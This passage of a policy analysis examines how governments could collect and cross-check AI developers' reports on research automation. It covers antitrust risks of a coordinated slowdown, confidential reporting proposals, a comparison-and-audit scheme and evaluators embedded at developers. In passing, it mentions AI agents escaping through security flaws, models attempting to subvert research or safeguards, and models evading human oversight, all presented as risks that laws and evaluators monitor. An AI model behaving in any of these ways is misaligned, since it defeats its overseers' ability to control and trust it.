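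Shared software and consultants are harder to classify. Two federal appeals courts recently considered claims that companies had fixed prices through common pricing software. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public data. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that one of the courts, the Third Circuit, revived such a claim.

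No court appears to have applied this reasoning to automation reports. By analogy, developers would take little risk by reading each other's published figures, but much more if they all gave unpublished figures to one consultant who then advised each of them on what to report.

European law reaches further. Mayer Brown notes that EU enforcers can act against concerted practices and exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Companies may still adapt independently to what they see their rivals do.

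The European Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2023, have no equivalent of the American five-firm zone. Officials consider how sensitive, recent and detailed the information is and how the market works. Even a public announcement can raise concerns if it signals a company's intentions to its rivals. A developer that publishes last quarter's acceleration and explains its method has an obvious reason to do so, because governments and the public need the figure. It would run a much greater legal risk if it announced that it would stay below 2x next year provided its rivals did the same.

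Developers could probably coordinate tacitly without breaking competition law in either the US or Europe, so a regulator can't rely on competition authorities to keep the reports independent.

A developer that reports to a government because the law requires it is not telling a rival anything or making an agreement with anyone. But the requirement doesn't cover side conversations, so developers that met to settle what they would all file could still be breaking competition law. If they agreed on false figures, they could also be breaking laws against misleading the government, whatever the effect on customers.

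If a government publishes the reports itself, developers don't need to exchange them, which solves their legal problem. The regulator still has to consider that publication might help developers coordinate. The Danish firms got their rivals' prices from the competition authority, and they could raise their own without communicating with one another.

### What developers must report now

No American or European rule appears to require developers to report how far they have automated their research or how much faster it has become. The closest requirements concern risk.

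California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Three states now have laws on safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind the disclosure proposal mentioned earlier, but Congress has passed no equivalent.

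Chan and colleagues point out that in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the main stage of training, and that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of it. Officials can use these figures to help identify the largest models, but not to find out whether people or AI systems designed the training run.

### Two proposals for confidential reporting

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* contains the most detailed plan for closing this gap. The plan would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Each would send the federal government a confidential report on research automation every quarter. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file another within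 four business days of discovering the change. ARI based these reports on the quarterly and urgent reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The reports would mainly cover things an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous work in each category of research. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI replaces, would only supplement these measures. Developers would also report how much of AI's output people review, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess it.

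ARI's plan combines all three ways of disclosing. The government would keep most of the information confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual aggregate report.

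Annual figures would conceal more than quarterly ones. In the earlier example, one developer's switch from 1.3x to 1.8x raised the quarterly mean of five developers by 0.1x. If the switch came in the last quarter of the year, it would raise the annual mean by only 0.025x. A developer might also relax its own oversight after reading in the public summaries that its rivals check little of AI's output.

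ARI says no developer should be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. It would protect developers that correct their own mistakes in good faith and punish those that knowingly make false statements. This reduces the incentive to understate but doesn't remove it, because the government could still use what it learns from the reports to impose stricter reporting duties and shape the next set of safety standards.

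ARI explicitly rejects setting safety standards by averaging industry practice, so the plan isn't a yardstick scheme. But a developer that demonstrates stronger safety measures could prompt the government to raise the minimum for everyone. The best performer would then face some of the disincentive that a best-practice yardstick creates, though a government that uses its own judgement could take account of this.

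The other proposal, from Chan and colleagues, is confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They consider four of their metrics promising for this: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. These are among the metrics that developers would be least willing to publish. Chan and colleagues also expect lagging companies to be reluctant to reveal their position in computing efficiency, and think aggregates would make this less sensitive. They don't say how many companies an aggregate would need, and one covering only two or three would do little to hide each company's figures.

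### Calls to slow down together

What developers may tell one another became an urgent question in September 2026, when several of their leaders called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that those in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments eventually seek a global arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

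Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes what the second step could involve. Developers might agree to pause at certain levels of capability until a model passed safety tests, or to limit computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on using AI to improve AI would be an agreement about research automation itself, and developers would need something like automation reports to check that everyone was complying.

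Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Without an exemption, the legal risk depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. American courts treat an agreement between competitors simply to restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they usually weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow development could fall into the first category. Developers would be safer if they invested jointly in safety research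 while each decided its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, offers only partial protection.

Good intentions may not protect developers under competition law. In 1978, an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that companies can't defend a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers calling for a joint slowdown make a very similar argument.

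There is also a European precedent, cited in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026). In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on technology that would clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be coordinating for the opposite purpose, to make their products safer, but they too would be limiting technical development.

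The first lawsuit came within days. Its plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The leaders publicly favoured a slower pace, but they could support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out.

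Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit such work. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

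Critics outside government are harsher. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) carried a debate over whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

Woodward also cited a 2014 policy statement in which the DOJ and FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It is a good model for some exchanges between AI developers, such as a warning that an agent had escaped through a particular security flaw. But the statement concerned technical information about threats, and it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, for example by promising to keep AI's share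 of research below 30% until June.

Developers that want more certainty can use the DOJ's business-review process, in which companies describe a planned arrangement and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department would be less likely to challenge a plan in which developers send figures to an independent body that publishes only old, rounded averages than one in which they show each other their current figures.

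Developers can also ask for legislation, as Amodei did in November when he called for a legal speed limit. American law generally protects companies that lobby together. If Congress set a limit, each developer could obey it without making an agreement with its rivals, but the government would need to measure each developer's speed.

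## How could a comparison scheme be built to survive coordination?

A government that wants to know how fast each developer's research is moving could combine yardstick competition with audits. Comparing reports can't expose developers that all understate by the same amount, and auditing takes time and skilled people. No government or developer appears to have proposed the scheme below, and its thresholds are illustrative.

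### A scheme in six steps

1. The regulator sets a common definition of research acceleration, with one baseline, one index and one method, before the quarter begins.
2. All developers file sealed reports on the same day, and the regulator opens them together.
3. The regulator adjusts the figures for observable differences, such as computing power and headcount, by a rule it has announced in advance.
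4. It compares each adjusted figure with the others' average.
5. If the gap exceeds 0.5x in either direction, it audits that developer. It also audits one developer chosen at random from those it hasn't flagged.
6. It checks the average of all the reports against outside anchors, which are measures of research acceleration that don't come from the developers' reports. If they clearly disagree, it audits everyone.

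A common filing date means that no developer has to go first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes measuring automation as a collective action problem, because a developer that measures or shares such figures alone may be put at a disadvantage with competitors and regulators. Sealing the reports also stops a developer from copying its rivals that quarter. A developer could still base its report on what it thinks its rivals reported last time, so the regulator should tell an audited developer only that it is being audited. Because some audits are random, the notice reveals little about the average.

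The adjustment needs to be simple, because five developers provide too little data for a regression. For example, the regulator could subtract 0.2x from the total speedup of any developer whose computing power grew twice as fast as in the baseline period, so a developer at 2.0x would count as 1.8x. This correction might not matter much for Anthropic, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the company's acceleration.

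Headcount is harder to adjust for, because AI can change it. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the number of researchers as a possible sign of automation. If AI let a developer do the same research with half the staff, a rule that divided progress by headcount would show a 2x acceleration, even though the research was no faster. It would be safer to leave headcount out of the formula and let auditors consider it.

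The right threshold depends on how much honest figures differ. If each has a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the gap between one developer's figure and the others' average has a variance of

σ²(1 − ρ) × *n*/(*n* − 1).

With five developers and a σ of 0.4x, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.2x at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.37x at 0.3. If the gap is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5x would flag an honest developer about once every four years at the higher correlation and nearly once a quarter at the lower one.

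Because many flagged developers will be honest, a gap should lead to an audit and never directly to a penalty. The regulator would pay for the audit and punish only false statements. An audit would still take up employees' time, so developers would feel some pressure to stay near the average. The random audits reduce this pressure but don't remove it, because an outlier is certain to be audited, while each developer has a 20% chance of an audit if nobody is flagged.

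Auditors can check a developer's reported figure against the estimates its own managers use and those it gives investors, which lets them catch a false report without knowing the true acceleration. A developer that understates its acceleration usually needs two sets of figures, unless it has chosen a method that gives a low result.

### How precise is a capability index?

Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' estimates of automation to be far less reliable than the developers' own monitoring. An anchor is therefore better as a check on the industry's average than as a replacement for the reports.

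A capability index comes closest to measuring acceleration, because it tracks how fast models improve. METR used such an index to estimate 1.9x for Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

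An index that covers only public models can also miss recent progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the 1.7x figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was lower than METR's estimate because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A regulator that relied on public models would learn about an acceleration only after the developer had been benefiting from it for months.

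Even with full access, the estimate is too imprecise to expose moderate understatement. In the earlier example, joint understatement lowered the average report from 1.76x to 1.46x, and both figures fall within METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3x to 3x. METR's 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x corresponds to a standard error of about 0.33x. If evaluators made equally precise estimates with independent errors at all five developers, the average would have a standard error of about 0.15x, barely small enough to detect a shift of 0.3x. But if they all used METR's method, they would share some errors, which wouldn't average out.

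### A measure that OpenAI wants developers to share

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure for comparing developers, log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, before the model is trained further for particular uses, and a lower score is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the correct token has risen from about 37% to more than 45%.

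Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This faster progress doesn't mean that AI made OpenAI's research seven times faster. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited all at once from delayed research and unused computing power. OpenAI similarly credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only in part, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

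Anthropic responded in December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it can hide years of progress. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models improved through later training.

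The two companies' curves aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. A regulator could partly solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. A model with a loss of 0.8 per token and four characters per token has a loss of 0.2 per character. A model with a loss of 0.9 per token and five characters per token does worse per token but better per character, with a loss of 0.18.

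Pachocki also wants developers to adopt common limits on loss, which they would cross only after reaching milestones in their ability to monitor AI. These limits wouldn't depend on how rivals performed, so they aren't yardstick competition. But they would give developers a reason to shift effort to later training, and that shift would make loss a worse anchor.

### Tasks and computing power

Independent tests of how long a task AI can complete measure what models can do, but not how much they speed up research. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests also favour tasks a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling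 much shorter tasks in real research.

OpenAI's November update includes estimates for this real work. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. OpenAI made these estimates itself, so they would become an outside reference point only if independent evaluators rated a sample of the same tasks.

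Computing power is easier to count. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift some computing power towards running AI models inside the company, and a regulator could compare a developer's account of this shift with its suppliers' bills. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000.

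A fourfold rise in spending doesn't make research four times faster, because some agents repeat each other's work or produce nothing useful. But such a rise would be hard to reconcile with a report that AI had become less important. A regulator would learn more from how computing power is used than from the total. According to OpenAI, after it restricted work on its Astra model in August, computing for that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline, so a regulator watching only the total would have noticed little.

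### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a developer can examine unreleased models, internal estimates and computing records together. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made a less specific commitment by signing the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

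UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers now have work laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic can't block their publications and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. In METR's acceleration assessment, a separate project, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. The new terms might let METR publish more of its evidence, unless the details that explain the acceleration also describe the models' architecture.

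Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or what happens inside them.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
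|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access close to an employee's, no veto on publication |
| Anthropic | Accenture | How Anthropic trains and deploys its models | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrow reviews of biological risk | Needs permission to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards | Six people for four months |
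| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of OpenAI's four agreements covers research acceleration, and their terms would make it hard to study. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on about 15 staff interviews, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's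 pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Evaluators may also depend on the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. All the current arrangements are voluntary. Illinois's audit law will add legal requirements from 2028, but these would help this scheme only if auditors had to examine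 how developers measure their acceleration.

### Looking for signs of a cartel

Competition authorities use cartel screens, statistical tests for patterns that are more likely when firms coordinate. A screen helps an authority decide where to investigate, but it doesn't prove coordination. Three kinds of screen would be useful for automation reports.

The regulator can screen for coordination by looking for unusually low variance. In the earlier example, the five honest reports have a standard deviation of about 0.36x. If the developers coordinated on figures between 1.3x and 1.4x, it would drop to about 0.05x. The regulator can also look for sudden alignment, such as five developers revising their figures downwards in the same quarter or all adopting a method that gives lower results. A third sign is a break with outside measures. If reported acceleration had followed spending on agents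 for two years and then stayed flat while spending quadrupled, the regulator would want to know why.

With only five developers, chance alone can produce some of these patterns. If honest figures follow a normal distribution, their spread will be less than half its usual size in about 9% of quarters, or roughly once every three years. If each developer's figure is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all five will move in the same direction in one quarter out of 16 on average.

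A common shock makes false alarms even more likely. A chip shortage could lower every developer's acceleration in the same quarter. It could also narrow the spread, because the developer that relies most on agents would probably lose the most. An authority investigating concrete prices in one city can compare them with prices in other cities, but every leading AI developer would face the same shortage, so the regulator would have no unaffected comparison group.

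Outside measures can help distinguish a real shortage from coordinated understatement. The computing used for agents would fall along with the reports in a real shortage, but continue as before if developers were coordinating their understatement. A capability index would respond more slowly, since it needs several new models to show a change in pace. Developers that knew about the screens for coordination could evade them by adding small, random differences to their reports.

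### Four tests of the scheme

The table applies the scheme to the same five developers, called A to E. It assumes that all adjustments are zero.

| Scenario | True accelerations, A to E | Reports, A to E | Flagged by the 0.5x gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| E understates alone | 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x, 2.4x | 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x, 1.6x | Nobody |
| All understate by 0.3x | 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x, 2.4x | 1.2x, 1.3x, 1.4x, 1.3x, 2.1x | E |
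| E has a real breakthrough | 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x, 3.5x | The same as the true figures | A and E |
| A shortage slows everyone by 0.3x | 1.2x, 1.3x, 1.4x, 1.3x, 2.1x | The same as the true figures | E |

When E alone understates, comparison doesn't detect it, as in the earlier example. The random audit has a 20% chance of selecting E each quarter and a 59% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Comparison would work better against B. If B reported 1.0x instead of 1.6x, it would be 0.8x below the others' average and the regulator would audit it. Comparison therefore detects false reports that differ widely from the others, but a developer with unusually high acceleration has more reason to report a figure close to theirs.

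When all five understate by the same amount, E still stands out, so the regulator audits it and one other developer. If both reported less than their internal estimates, the regulator has good reason to audit the remaining three. If the five had instead coordinated on reports of 1.3x to 1.4x, the gap would not have flagged anyone. But their reports would have triggered the low-variance screen, and any developer selected for the random audit would have been understating.

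This makes the coordination fragile. Suppose one exposed report ends the coordination for everyone. With the payoffs and discount factor from the earlier repeated game, understating is then no longer worthwhile if audits expose it in more than about 39% of quarters, even without a fine. That result depends on invented payoffs and assumes that auditors find a second set of figures. If all the developers switched instead to a method that gives low results, their internal estimates would match their reports. Only an anchor could then reveal the error, and current anchors are too imprecise to detect 0.3x reliably.

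The scheme works best in cases like E's breakthrough. The regulator audits E, confirms the 3.5x, and learns of a major change months earlier than it might have otherwise. But E's figure also raises A's yardstick to 2.1x, which puts A 0.6x below it and triggers an unnecessary audit of A. The regulator can prevent this by repeating the comparison without E before it audits anyone else, which shrinks A's gap to about 0.13x.

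The shortage produces the same reports as joint understatement. The gap flags E again, and the sudden-alignment screen raises a false alarm about all five. The audits clear the developers, because their internal estimates match what they reported, but honest companies have had to defend themselves over a chip shortage. If the five had deliberately slowed down together, the reports and the anchors would look much the same, but auditors might find the decision in the companies' records.

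### Why not audit everyone?

With about five developers, the regulator could skip the trigger and audit all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which most of the leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This shows that joint participation is possible, but the exercise concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, so it doesn't show that all four would share their data on acceleration.

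The cost would be modest. Bot Mutiny puts METR's team for the Anthropic assessment at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. Five such teams working all year would employ 12 or 13 people and cost about $5 million, assuming $400,000 per person. One OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile would use roughly that much in agents over 220 working days at October's list prices.

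Skilled evaluators and access are the scarcer resources. Only a few organisations can do this work, and METR already has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR audited all five developers with the same method, any error in the method would affect all five results. The regulator could use two teams with different methods and have them swap developers each year.

Universal audits would catch E's solitary understatement, which comparison misses, and they wouldn't treat an honest outlier differently from anyone else. Comparison would still be useful. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI advances quickly. A regulator limited to one full audit per developer each year could therefore compare developers' quarterly reports to decide which audit to bring forward. Comparison can also test the auditors. If one team's estimates were consistently 0.4x above another's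 for the same developers, the regulator would know that the difference came from the method.

Comparing developers can also change how a regulator interprets a single audit. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when it added other developers' models, and an evaluator that looked only at Anthropic's models would have missed this discrepancy. To find it, METR needed only the test scores of rivals' models, not the rivals' automation reports, and it didn't have to impose any consequence on a developer for being far from the average. A regulator that audited every developer could likewise compare the results without the 0.5x trigger, and developers would then have less reason to keep their figures close together.
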